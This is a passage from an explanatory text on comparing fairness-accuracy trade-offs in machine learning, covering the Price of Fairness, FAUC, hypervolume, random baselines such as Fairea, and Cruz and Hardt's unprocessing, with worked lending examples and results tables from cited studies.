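Here w* is the set of weights that minimizes loss without a fairness constraint, and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0.5 means the fairness penalty must be at most half that of w*. The Price of Fairness is 1 when α is 1, and it stays the same or rises as α falls.

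The same formula works with the error rate in place of the loss and the demographic parity gap in place of the penalty. The lender's most accurate rule has an error of 24.5% and a gap of 0.60. The most accurate rule with half that gap has an error of 27.5%, so the Price of Fairness at α = 0.5 is 27.5/24.5 = 1.12. Eliminating the gap raises the error to 33.5% and the Price of Fairness to 1.37.

### Six datasets

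The study covered six datasets of very different sizes.

| Dataset | Prediction | Model | Records | Smaller group | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | Linear | 1,994 | 227 | Race |
| COMPAS | Violent reoffending within two years | Logistic | 3,373 | 1,455 | Race |
| Sentencing | Length of sentence | Linear | 5,969 | 385 | Gender |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | Logistic | 27,478 | 12,079 | Gender |
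| Default | Default on credit card payments | Logistic | 30,000 | 11,888 | Gender |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Logistic | 32,561 | 10,771 | Gender |

Berk and colleagues evaluated every model by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. For the three largest datasets, they drew a random sample of 30% to 50% of the records and repeated the whole procedure three times with new samples. They computed the penalties from a random selection of pairs. For Communities and Crime they used 454 of about 401,000 possible pairs, and they report that adding more did not substantially improve the curves. They used mean squared error for both kinds of model, calculating it from the predicted probabilities for logistic regression.

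The curves differed widely. Under the individual penalty, error rose at a roughly constant rate as unfairness fell on Adult, Communities and Crime, Law School and Sentencing. On COMPAS and Default, unfairness fell with almost no increase in error up to a certain point, after which error rose sharply. Individual fairness increased error more than group fairness on most datasets, but on COMPAS and Default the order reversed at small amounts of unfairness.

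The price of fairness also varied across datasets. Tightening the constraint raised the error only mildly on COMPAS and Sentencing, but steadily on Communities and Crime and on Law School. On Communities and Crime and on Sentencing, the price rose at a similar rate under each fairness penalty. On Default, the price of group and hybrid fairness rose substantially, while the price of individual fairness was much more stable. Berk and colleagues concluded that the trade-off depends heavily on the domain and found no general rule that practitioners could apply to a new dataset.

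Berk and colleagues also compared a single model for everyone, which could not use the protected attribute as a feature, with separate models for the two groups. Separate models can always match a single model by using the same weights for both groups, so in theory they should never have a worse trade-off. On test data, however, the separate models barely improved the curves and made them worse at some values of λ. Berk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Cross-validation tended to select a larger γ for the separate models, and the stronger restriction on the weights removed much of their advantage.

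### A more accurate model with a higher price

Suppose a lender is choosing between two models, L and T. Without a fairness constraint, L has a demographic parity gap of 0.10 and T has a gap of 0.30.

| Demographic parity gap | Error of L | Error of T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | – | 15% |
| 0.15 | – | 16.5% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 18% |

T has a higher Price of Fairness than L, even though it makes three fewer errors per hundred applicants at both gaps that L reaches. With α at 0.5, each model must halve its gap. Reducing L's gap from 0.10 to 0.05 raises its error from 20% to 21%, a price of 1.05. Reducing T's gap from 0.30 to 0.15 raises its error from 15% to 16.5%, a price of 1.10.

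The ranking is wrong because both reference points come from the model being evaluated. The model's unconstrained gap determines how fair it has to become, and the formula divides by its unconstrained error. Requiring the same gap from both models corrects only the first reference point and makes the result worse here. At a gap of 0.05, T's error is 18/15 = 1.20 times its starting value, while L's is still 1.05 times.

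A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has the lowest possible Price of Fairness. In the two-group example, rejecting all 200 applicants gives an error of 48.5% and a gap of zero, so no constraint can raise the error and the price is 1 at every α. Because a constant prediction satisfies any constraint, the price of a better model can never exceed the best constant model's loss divided by the unconstrained model's loss. A model that is only slightly better than a constant will therefore have a low price, however unfair it was to begin with.

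This also complicates comparisons between datasets. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models perform poorly on some of the six datasets, and say they were not trying to build the most accurate models. A low Price of Fairness may therefore mean that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly on that dataset, or that the regression was not very accurate to begin with.

The same reversal occurs with real data. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) tested several methods on Communities and Crime over 30 random splits. They measured unfairness by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the groups, at any cut-off, in the share of predictions below that cut-off. One of their linear models used Berk and colleagues' penalty, and one of their random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees,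 used a fairness method by Agarwal and colleagues.

| Model | Error, unconstrained | Error, fairer | Unfairness, unconstrained | Unfairness, fairer | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| Random forest | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1.45 |

Both models kept about 29% of their original unfairness, so the ratios correspond to nearly the same α. The ratios only approximate the Price of Fairness, because each comes from one tuned model rather than the lowest possible error at that α. By this measure the forest lost far more accuracy, but it still ended up with lower error and lower unfairness than the other model.

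In a shorter version of their paper, Berk and colleagues introduce the Price of Fairness as a measure for comparing datasets. The full paper also uses it to compare notions of fairness and ways of handling the protected attribute, always within linear or logistic regression. It was not designed to rank learning algorithms. Berk and colleagues warn that one fairness penalty can have a higher price than another even when its absolute values are smaller, because the price measures relative improvement.

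The comparison of single and separate models comes closest to ranking algorithms, since each has its own unconstrained version. Their original curves were similar, but their Price of Fairness differed on two datasets. Compared with separate models, a single model had a much higher Price of Fairness for group fairness on Law School and a substantially lower one for individual fairness on Adult. Some of that difference may come from the unconstrained versions used as starting points.

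The price does rank methods correctly if they give the same rule without a constraint. In the two-group example, a lender can use a separate threshold for each group or a single threshold for everyone. Without a constraint, both methods give the same rule, with 24.5% error and a gap of 0.60. At a gap of zero, separate thresholds have 33.5% error and a price of 1.37, while a single threshold has 48.5% error and a price of 1.98, so price and error rank the two methods in the same order.

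### Relative and absolute cost

Dividing by the unconstrained error makes the same increase in error look larger for a more accurate model. Suppose a third model, U, has an error of 10% without a constraint and 10.8% when a constraint halves its gap. Its price is 1.08, higher than L's 1.05, even though its error rises by 0.8 percentage points and L's rises by 1. Dividing accuracies instead reverses the order, because U keeps 99.1% of its accuracy and L keeps 98.8%. A sound ranking should not depend on whether a researcher divides errors or accuracies, since accuracy is one minus the error.

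Subtracting avoids this inconsistency but still does not put L and T in the right order. At α = 0.5, L's error rises by one percentage point and T's by 1.5. The increase is useful to a lender who already uses T and wants to know how much more error a fairer version would have. But a lender choosing between L and T needs to compare their total errors at a gap the lender is willing to accept.

Relative figures can also hide a better algorithm. Chzhen and colleagues compared two ways of making a linear model fairer when predicting students' grades from survey data. Their own method had about 30% more error than the other and about 82% less unfairness, which they present as a favourable trade-off. But on the same data, a random forest with Agarwal and colleagues' method had both lower error (0.065 against 0.203) and lower unfairness (0.07 against 0.09) than their linear model.

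A relative measure can still compare algorithms fairly if they all share a reference point. In *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) require a model's unfairness to be at most a fraction α of the unfairness of the regression function, which is the best possible prediction from a person's features and protected attribute. That function is the same whether a researcher trains a linear model or a forest. They measure unfairness as the average squared distance that predictions would have to move for all groups to have the same distribution of predictions. They measure lost accuracy as the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the regression function.

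With these definitions they prove that

lowest cost at α = (1 − √α)² × lowest cost of complete parity

At α = 0.5 the factor is 0.086, so removing half of the unfairness raises the error less than a tenth as much as removing all of it. The best model at each α is a weighted average of the regression function and the best completely fair predictor, with weights √α and 1 − √α. In practice, researchers have to estimate the regression function. But any shared denominator would put L and T in the right order. At a gap of 0.05, dividing both errors by 15% gives 1.40 for L and 1.20 for T.

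### Why λ is not a common axis

Many training methods have a penalty weight λ, but plotting error against it does not remove the need for a reference point. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss, so its meaning changes with the units of either. Multiplying the penalty by 100 and dividing λ by 100 gives the same model. For the lender's original scores, λ = 1 adds 0.19 to the objective under the group penalty and 1.32 under the individual penalty. In Berk and colleagues' experiments, the best γ also grew with λ, so models with different values of λ differed in both settings.

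Zhao and Ng (2026) dealt with this in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* by plotting the fairness each model achieved. They studied a form of individual fairness in which people with similar features should get similar predictions. Their penalty compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. They tested it against two penalties on the differences between predictions within pairs of similar people, one of which adjusts for how many similar people each person has. They used every method to train the same small neural network. The table gives results on test data from Adult. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

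| Penalty | λ | Average difference between similar people | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.262 | 0.877 |
| Neighbourhood average | 5 | 0.233 | 0.877 |
| Pairs, adjusted | 1 | 0.235 | 0.877 |
| Pairs, unadjusted | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.873 |

The three penalties reached almost the same level of unfairness at values of λ up to fifty times apart, so comparing them at equal λ would have been misleading. On a salary dataset, for example, the typical error at λ = 0.1 was about 5,300 with no penalty, 5,500 with the adjusted pair penalty and 10,700 with the unadjusted one. The adjusted penalty raised the error much less, but it also lowered the average difference between similar people only from 0.083 to 0.078, while the unadjusted one lowered it to 0.033.

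Even with a single penalty, the same λ can produce different amounts of fairness on different datasets. Zhao and Ng's penalty at λ = 500 reduced the average difference by 25% on Adult and 68% on COMPAS. On the salary data, λ = 0.3 reduced both the difference and the test error compared with no penalty. A Price of Fairness calculated from those test errors would be below 1, which is impossible when it is calculated from the training loss, because w* already minimises that loss.

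Small changes to a method can also change the scale of λ. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compares a fairness penalty with a version that lacks one smoothing step. To reach the same unfairness on Adult, the full method needed a λ of 200 and the reduced version needed 1,000. At that level of unfairness, the full method also had the lower logistic loss, 0.43 against 0.57.

Some methods have no λ. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) compares Berk and colleagues' group penalty with Agarwal and colleagues' method, whose setting is a limit on unfairness, and with a new method, whose setting is the amount of inefficiency it permits. The paper uses a different range for every setting on each dataset. For the group penalty, λ runs from 0.5 to 10 on Communities and Crime and from 0.2 to 4 on a law school dataset. The paper then plots mean squared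 error against two unfairness measures calculated from the predictions. On the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the group penalty did well when errors were small, but allowing more error brought no further improvement. As with boundary covariance, equal averages do not guarantee similar distributions. The new method was consistently best on the other measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is the quantity it minimises. Plotting the methods on the same axes makes them comparable, but the choice of unfairness measure can still favour one of them.

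A researcher can also fix the error and compare the unfairness. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) does this because the settings of the methods it compares don't mean the same thing from one method to another. It counts a method as better than another if it is less unfair at every level of error. If the lender accepts errors of up to 20%, T can reach a gap of 0.05, but L can only reach 0.10. When two curves cross, neither method is better by this rule, which is one reason researchers also summarise whole curves by the area they enclose.

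## Scoring whole trade-off curves with a single number

A trade-off score reduces a curve of accuracy against unfairness to one number, usually an area. It can rank two methods even when their curves cross, but the ranking depends on how much weight the score gives each level of fairness.

### The curve of best accuracy

Little and colleagues begin with a collection of fitted models, H, which may come from one learning algorithm or from several unrelated ones. Each model has an accuracy and a fairness between 0 and 1. For demographic parity, fairness is one minus the gap, so the lender's most accurate rule, with a gap of 0.60, has a fairness of 0.40. The tradeoff-between-fairness-and-accuracy curve, or TAF curve, is

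TAF(f) = highest accuracy of any model in H whose fairness is at least f

To build the curve, the algorithm sorts the models from the fairest to the least fair. It starts with the constant model, whose fairness is 1. It then goes down the list and keeps a model only if it is more accurate than every model kept so far. If a newly kept model is as fair as the previous one, it replaces the previous one. Sorting takes most of the computing time, so the method is fast even for large collections.

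The lender's three rules give a staircase, with accuracy of 75.5% up to a fairness of 0.40, 72.5% up to 0.70 and 66.5% up to 1. The first step starts at a fairness of zero, although none of the rules is that unfair, because a lender who tolerates a gap larger than 0.60 can still use the rule with a gap of 0.60.

The score is the fairness area under the curve, or FAUC:

FAUC = ∫ TAF(f) w(f) df / ∫ w(f) df

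Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the weight w(f) sets how much accuracy at fairness f counts. FAUC is a weighted average of accuracy across levels of fairness. If every level counts equally, the FAUC for the lender's three rules is 0.40 × 0.755 + 0.30 × 0.725 + 0.30 × 0.665 = 0.719.

### The weight decides the ranking

Suppose a lender compares two families of models, G and H.

| Fairness | Accuracy of G | Accuracy of H |
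|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.80 | 85% | 82% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 80% | 82% |
| 0.95 to 1 | 60% | 60% |

When all fairness levels are weighted equally, family G scores higher than family H, 0.830 to 0.809. When only fairness levels above 0.80 count, H scores higher, 0.765 to 0.750. The two tie when the threshold is 0.70.

All of G's advantage comes from fairness levels below 0.80, where it may not have any useful models. Its model with 85% accuracy could have a fairness of exactly 0.80, and the curve would still show 85% accuracy at every level from zero to 0.80. Little and colleagues warn that this first step can dominate the score, and suggest giving weight only to the fairness levels that matter in the application.

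They also prove that if a person's preferences between curves meet certain conditions, there is a non-negative weight for which ranking curves by FAUC matches the person's own ranking. The person must be able to compare any two curves, and the comparisons must be transitive (someone who prefers the first curve to the second and the second to the third must prefer the first to the third). Very small changes in a curve must not cause sudden reversals, and a curve that is at least as high everywhere must be considered at least as good. The value of more accuracy at one level of fairness must not depend on the accuracy at other levels. When a curve is flat, its value must rise in proportion to its accuracy. Someone who cares only about accuracy, for example, puts all the weight at a fairness of zero.

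Little and colleagues conclude that some version of FAUC represents anyone's views, but the condition about independence excludes an ordinary case. Suppose a lender will use just one model and values it at its accuracy minus half its gap. G's model at a fairness of 0.80 is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, and its model at 0.95 is worth 0.80 − 0.025 = 0.775, so the lender picks the fairer one. Raising the first model's accuracy to 87% makes it worth only 0.77, so the lender still picks the fairer one and gains nothing. If the fairer model did not exist, the lender would gain 0.02 from the same improvement. No weight can represent this lender, because accuracy at a fairness of 0.80 would need a weight of zero when the fairer model is available and a positive weight when it isn't.

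Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't determine which weight to use. Little and colleagues leave that choice to a wide range of stakeholders, and caution that a weight chosen without them may favour the people who already make the decisions.

### Results on five datasets

Little and colleagues used FAUC to test FairStacks, their method for combining fitted models. FairStacks takes a weighted sum of the models' scores and chooses the weights that minimise the loss, subject to a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores. This difference is a proxy for fairness and is closely related to boundary covariance, but in their experiments they measured fairness from the actual decisions.

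The researchers used half of each dataset to train the base models, a quarter to combine them and a quarter for testing. They tried 20 values of each method's fairness setting and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives FAUC for demographic parity on four of the five datasets, counting only fairness above 0.80. Default is the credit card dataset that Berk and colleagues also used.

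| Method | Adult, sex | Bank, age | COMPAS, race | Default, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.772 | 0.920 | 0.524 | 0.848 |
| Adversarial training | 0.836 | 0.883 | 0.629 | 0.778 |
| Adversarial tree boosting | 0.830 | 0.877 | 0.641 | 0.850 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 0.797 | 0.898 | 0.622 | 0.778 |
| FairStacks, trees of a random forest | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.773 | 0.921 |
| FairStacks, all models | 0.866 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.933 |

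The two adversarial methods train a classifier against a second model that tries to guess each person's group from the predictions. The version in the last row scored highest on every dataset, including the fifth, Communities and Crime, but it also had the largest collection of inputs, which included all three rival fairness methods. The version that used only the trees of a random forest is better evidence for FairStacks. It beat the ordinary random forest and all three rivals on these four datasets.

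The scores are harder to interpret as accuracies. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so a FAUC of 0.796 on COMPAS requires a model that is at least 79.6% accurate. Ordinary logistic regression reached only 66.4% in the COMPAS experiment by Zafar and colleagues. Differences in data preparation or the measure of accuracy may explain the gap. The table is safer for comparing methods than for predicting how often a classifier will be right.

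Little and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.80 to reflect the US 80% rule of thumb. However, that rule uses the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates, while their fairness measure uses the difference between the rates. On Adult, logistic regression accepted 8% of women and 26% of men, which gives it a fairness of 0.82 and passes the cut-off, even though the ratio of the two rates is only 31%.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

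Hypervolume, a measure from multi-objective optimisation (the study of problems with several competing goals), is the size of the region between a set of solutions and a reference point that represents a bad result. Each model covers the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and overlaps count once. When the reference point is zero accuracy and a gap of 1, and the collection includes a constant model, hypervolume equals FAUC with uniform weight. The lender's three rules therefore score 0.719 again under these conditions.

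Hypervolume also works with more than two goals. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare glaucoma detection systems on accuracy and two equalised odds gaps, one between men and women and one between racial groups. Curves are hard to compare by eye in three dimensions, but hypervolume still gives each system a single score.

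The choice of reference point implicitly weights the score. With the reference point at a gap of 1, G scores 0.830 and H scores 0.809. Moving it to a gap of 0.20 changes the scores to 0.150 and 0.153, so H overtakes G. The reference point's accuracy also matters. Suppose model P has 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10, and model Q has 75% accuracy and a gap of 0.02.

| Reference point | Hypervolume of P | Hypervolume of Q |
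|---|---|---|
| 70% accuracy, gap 0.20 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 |
| 50% accuracy, gap 0.20 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045 |

If researchers set the reference point at the worst result in the study, adding a third method with 50% accuracy can reverse the ranking of P and Q.

Sakata and Fukuchi take their reference point from the results. They rescale accuracy and the demographic parity gap so that the lowest and highest values across all methods and runs become 0 and 1. They then place the reference point slightly beyond the worst value on each axis, at an accuracy of −1/(N − 1) and a gap of 1 + 1/(N − 1), where N is the largest number of non-dominated models that any method produced in one run. They varied N − 1 from 2 to 80 to check how much this choice matters. The rankings stayed the same on CelebA and Adult and changed only a little on COMPAS and on UTKFace,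 a collection of face photographs.

Ordinary hypervolume ignores dominated models, so a method can score well even if many of its settings give poor results. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add an inverted hypervolume, which measures the area between the models and a reference point near the best corner, so smaller values are better. They compared their method, GFB, with FairBiNN. GFB trains a network so that later changes to group thresholds reduce accuracy less, while FairBiNN needs retraining for each new level of fairness.

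| Dataset | Hypervolume, FairBiNN | Hypervolume, GFB | Inverted, FairBiNN | Inverted, GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.692 | 0.820 | 0.383 | 0.227 |
| UTKFace | 0.888 | 0.858 | 0.258 | 0.101 |
| Adult | 0.755 | 0.801 | 0.351 | 0.251 |
| COMPAS | 0.841 | 0.816 | 0.216 | 0.140 |

On UTKFace and COMPAS, the two measures rank the methods differently. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that FairBiNN produces some very good trade-offs there but poor ones at other settings. On COMPAS, the difference in ordinary hypervolume is small compared with the variation between the five runs. Tuning may also have helped GFB on this measure, because the researchers chose its final version by hypervolume on validation data but chose two other methods, EPO and YOTO, by their loss.

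The inverted measure can also penalise a good model. With the reference point at 100% accuracy and a gap of zero, the lender's three rules have an inverted hypervolume of 0.156. Removing the most accurate rule improves this to 0.083, even though no classifier with the same gap can be more accurate than that rule. Ordinary hypervolume correctly worsens, from 0.719 to 0.707.

Özbulak and colleagues combine hypervolume with four other quantities: the number of non-dominated models, their share of all models, how evenly they are spaced and how wide a range they cover. They plot all five on a radar chart and use the enclosed area as an overall score. In one simulation, a system with a single non-dominated model had a hypervolume of 0.24 and an overall score of 0.12, while a system with eight had a hypervolume of 0.09 and an overall score of 0.43. The first system received the maximum score for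 even spacing, although it had only one such model. The two measures also ranked the systems differently in the glaucoma experiment, where hypervolume was 0.76 for the first and 0.73 for the second, and the overall scores were 0.28 and 0.35. Özbulak and colleagues favour the second system in both cases, but they also call hypervolume the more reliable measure. A hospital that will use only one model has little reason to prefer a system because it offers many.

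The choice of accuracy and fairness measures also affects the result. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, compared three ways of weighting the training cases for a random forest on 11 datasets. One searched for good weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, another used a fixed formula, and the third gave every case the same weight. With accuracy and demographic parity as the axes, the genetic algorithm had significantly higher hypervolume than both alternatives on 10 datasets, but on only two when the researchers replaced demographic parity with a measure based on false negative rates. They suggest that a model can sometimes improve demographic parity by giving worse outcomes to every group.

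### What a score has to beat

Ignoring the classifier for a random share of applicants narrows the demographic parity gap. If the lender uses the most accurate rule for a random half of applicants and rejects the rest, the acceptance rates fall from 80% and 20% to 40% and 10%. The gap halves to 0.30, and accuracy is 63.5%, the average of the rule's 75.5% and the 51.5% that comes from rejecting everyone. A fairness method that reached only 63.5% at that gap would be no better than this random rejection, while the best rule at that gap is 72.5% accurate.

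Fairea, a benchmark that Hort and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses such random changes as its baseline. It replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, as *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) describes. For the lender, each step that replaces another 10% with rejections lowers accuracy by 2.4 points and the gap by 0.06. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) explains how Fairea joins these points to the original model and divides the plane into five regions:

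| Region | Change from the original model |
|---|---|
| Win-win | More accurate and fairer |
| Good | Fairer and less accurate, but better than the random baseline |
| Bad | Fairer and less accurate, and worse than the random baseline |
| Inverted | More accurate and less fair |
| Lose-lose | Less accurate and less fair |

Researchers can then count how many of a method's results fall in each region. In an example from *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023), 75 of 150 results (50%) are win-win and 15 (10%) are good. The regions depend on the original model, so counts for methods with different base models are not directly comparable.

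Fairea's "good" rating is a low standard. Accepting everyone above 0.25 gives the lender 69.5% accuracy at a gap of 0.30. This rule would be rated good because it is six points above the random baseline, but it is three points worse than the best rule at the same gap.

The random baseline also gives FAUC a more useful starting point than zero. Little and colleagues describe a version of their curve that allows random mixtures of models, which replaces the staircase with straight lines. This version never scores lower than the original, although they note that random decisions may conflict with demands for transparency and auditing. By randomly mixing only the most accurate rule and "reject all", the lender would score 0.683 with uniform weight. The best possible score for any classifier is 0.733, so the lender can get nearly all of that score without any fairness method. If only fairness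 above 0.80 counts, the random mixture scores 0.555 and the best possible score is 0.685, which leaves much more room to tell methods apart.

Some published methods have failed to beat random changes. In *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016) tested two deliberately naive methods. Random relabelling accepts randomly chosen people from the disadvantaged group whom the classifier had rejected, in sufficient numbers to close the gap. Random massaging makes similar changes to the training labels and then trains a new classifier. Their own method, the shifted decision boundary, accepts the rejected people who were closest to the threshold. The table gives their results for logistic regression on Adult.

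| Method | Error | Demographic parity gap | Resilience to random bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.46 |
| Random relabelling | 0.208 | 0.004 | 0.47 |
| Random massaging | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.43 |
| Shifted boundary | 0.180 | 0.006 | 0.54 |

Learning Fair Representations, an established method that tries to hide group membership in the data, had an error of 0.230 and a gap of 0.002 in earlier work. Random relabelling made two fewer errors per hundred people at almost the same gap. Fish and colleagues' own method did better than both, but an earlier decision-tree method had an even lower error of 0.160, with a gap of 0.009.

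The last column reports an extra test meant to tell sensible methods from naive ones. The researchers randomly assign each person a new attribute that is unrelated to the outcome. Among people with one value of this attribute, they change 20% of the positive training labels to negative. They then train the method on the altered labels and measure how many of the truly positive people in that group it accepts. A method that corrects for the artificial discrimination should accept more of them.

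On Adult, the shifted boundary scored highest for all three learning algorithms in the study. The test was less decisive on a German credit dataset with 1,000 records, where random relabelling scored 0.863 and the shifted boundary 0.860 for AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules. Resilience is a true positive rate, so a classifier that accepts everyone scores a perfect 1. The number is therefore useful only alongside accuracy and the gap. Fish and colleagues recommend using all three, and regard resilience as a minimum requirement for individual fairness.

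### Adjusting for the acceptance rate

Changing the threshold of a single classifier can also make it look fairer. At the extreme thresholds it accepts everyone or no one, so the demographic parity gap disappears even though the classifier still ranks people the same way. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) therefore argues that accuracy and the gap are not comparable between classifiers with different acceptance rates, and proposes adjusting both for this rate.

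Let π be the classifier's acceptance rate, π₀ the share of people who are truly positive, and α the share who belong to the favoured group. A classifier that accepts people at random at rate π has an accuracy of

R = π₀π + (1 − π₀)(1 − π)

The adjusted accuracy is Cohen's kappa, κ = (accuracy − R)/(1 − R), which is 0 for random decisions and 1 for perfect ones. The gap is largest when the classifier accepts everyone in the favoured group before anyone in the other, so its maximum is

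d_max = min(π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α))

The normalised gap is the actual gap divided by d_max.

With this adjustment, the lender's coin toss no longer looks like an improvement in fairness. The most accurate rule accepts half of all applicants, so d_max is 1 and the normalised gap is 0.60. Rejecting a random half of applicants lowers the raw gap to 0.30, but it also lowers the acceptance rate to 25% and d_max to 0.50, so the normalised gap is still 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The best rule with a raw gap of 0.30 accepts 35% of applicants and has a normalised gap of 0.43.

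Žliobaitė found a similar effect on the Adult dataset. The table compares the true outcomes with ordinary logistic regression and two classifiers trained on massaged labels. This version of massaging changes the labels of the lowest-ranked men with positive outcomes and the highest-ranked women with negative ones. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class.

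| Decisions | Accepted | Accuracy | Gap | Kappa | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 24.7% | 100% | 0.199 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression | 20.2% | 84.9% | 0.183 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression, massaged | 22.1% | 83.5% | 0.069 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Naive Bayes, massaged | 15.4% | 81.5% | 0.068 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Ordinary logistic regression has a smaller raw gap than the true outcomes, but only because it accepts fewer people; its normalised gap is larger. The two massaged classifiers have almost the same raw gap, but the massaged logistic regression accepts men and women more evenly, given its acceptance rate.

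The raw gap still matters to applicants because it is the actual difference in their chances of acceptance. The normalised gap is more informative about how the classifier ranks them. When a lender has a fixed number of loans to give, every classifier must have the same acceptance rate, and Žliobaitė recommends comparing raw accuracy and the raw gap.

### Scores and the search for models

FAUC and hypervolume work for any classifier because they use only its results, but this also makes them depend on which models the analysts fit. The lender's analysts had fitted only the single cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.25. Together with a constant model, these have a FAUC of 0.665 with uniform weight and no random mixing. Adding a single cut-off of 0.7 raises the FAUC to 0.674, even though the model type and the applicants are the same.

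Adding a model can never lower the TAF curve, so a team that tries 1,000 settings has an advantage over one that tries 20. On a finite test set, the team that tries more settings also has more chances to find a model that looks good by luck. Saini and colleagues limited the first advantage by allowing 1,000 model evaluations for each weighting method. However, the models with equal weights differed only in their random seed, while the genetic algorithm could try different weights each time, so the two methods' models were not equally varied.

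A low score may therefore come from a poor search or from a real limit on what is possible. The analysts' score of 0.674 is well below the 0.719 the lender gets from separate thresholds for each group, but the analysts could not tell from their score alone how much accuracy a better search or another learning algorithm would add.

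## Comparing methods after removing differences in their base models

A fairness method modifies a base model, so its results depend partly on how good that base model was. Suppose method X lowers the accuracy of boosted trees from 82% to 80%, and method Y lowers the accuracy of logistic regression from 78% to 77%. X ends up three points more accurate, but Y loses one point less. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the fairness method, because final accuracy also reflects the accuracy of the base model, and the drop depends on how unfair each base model was and how much each method reduced that unfairness.

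Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors have distorted comparisons between postprocessing and other fairness methods for years. First, a new method may beat postprocessing only because it started from a better base model. Second, preprocessing and training-time methods usually leave some gap between the groups' error rates, while researchers usually apply postprocessing until the rates are exactly equal, because popular software offers only that version. The stricter target lowers accuracy more, which makes postprocessing look worse than it is.

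### Unprocessing step by step

Cruz and Hardt remove both differences with a procedure that they call unprocessing, roughly the inverse of postprocessing:

1. Take any trained model, including one trained with a fairness method, and keep its scores but discard its threshold.
2. Choose a separate threshold for each group so that accuracy is as high as possible, with no limit on the gap. This is the unprocessing step, and it recovers the unconstrained model implicit in the scores.
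3. Return to the same scores and choose the group thresholds again, this time for the highest accuracy with a gap of at most r.

The second step puts all models on an equal footing without a constraint, and the third compares them at the same tolerance. Suppose X's 80% came with an equalised odds gap of 0.05 and Y's 77% with a gap of 0.10, and that the procedure gives these accuracies:

| Scores from | No limit on the gap | Gap of at most 0.10 | Gap of at most 0.05 |
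|---|---|---|---|
| X, boosted trees | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| Y, logistic regression | 78% | 77% | 76% |

At equal gaps the two sets of scores lose the same amount of accuracy, so Y's smaller drop came entirely from its looser tolerance. X's scores give accuracy four points higher in every column, including the one with no fairness constraint. Group thresholds reproduce both original results, 80% for X at a gap of 0.05 and 77% for Y at 0.10, so neither method improves on thresholds. If thresholds on X's scores had reached only 79% at 0.05, X would have had a one-point advantage over them.

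The steps also work with demographic parity. In the two-group example, the logistic regression trained with a covariance penalty of λ = 0.3 gives the three tiers scores of 0.65, 0.45 and 0.05 in group A and 0.95, 0.45 and 0.35 in group B. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, it is 72.5% accurate and has a gap of 0.30. Unprocessing sets the thresholds to, for example, 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, which restores the lender's most accurate rule, with 75.5% accuracy and a gap of 0.60. Thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B close the gap at 66.5% accuracy, which the penalty could not do at any λ. The penalty shifted each group's scores but kept their order within the group, so separate thresholds for each group can undo or extend its effect.

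An ordinary model hardly changes when it is unprocessed. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group, meaning that of the people who score 0.7, about 70% turn out positive in either group. Cruz and Hardt prove that the best threshold for such scores is the same for every group:

t = cost of a wrong acceptance / (cost of a wrong acceptance + cost of a wrong rejection)

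If accuracy is the goal, both errors cost the same and t is 0.5.

The third step needed a new calculation. Each threshold gives a group one pair of rates, its false positive rate and its true positive rate, and mixing thresholds at random gives the pairs in between. Exact equality forces all groups to share a single pair, so if one group's scores are more informative, some decisions about its members may have to be made at random to match the other groups' rates. With a tolerance of r, the groups' rates may differ by up to r. Overall error is a weighted sum of these rates, so finding the best combination is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software usually solves here in a few seconds. In one of Cruz and Hardt's illustrations, a tolerance of 0.05 removed the need for random decisions.

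### Eleven thousand models

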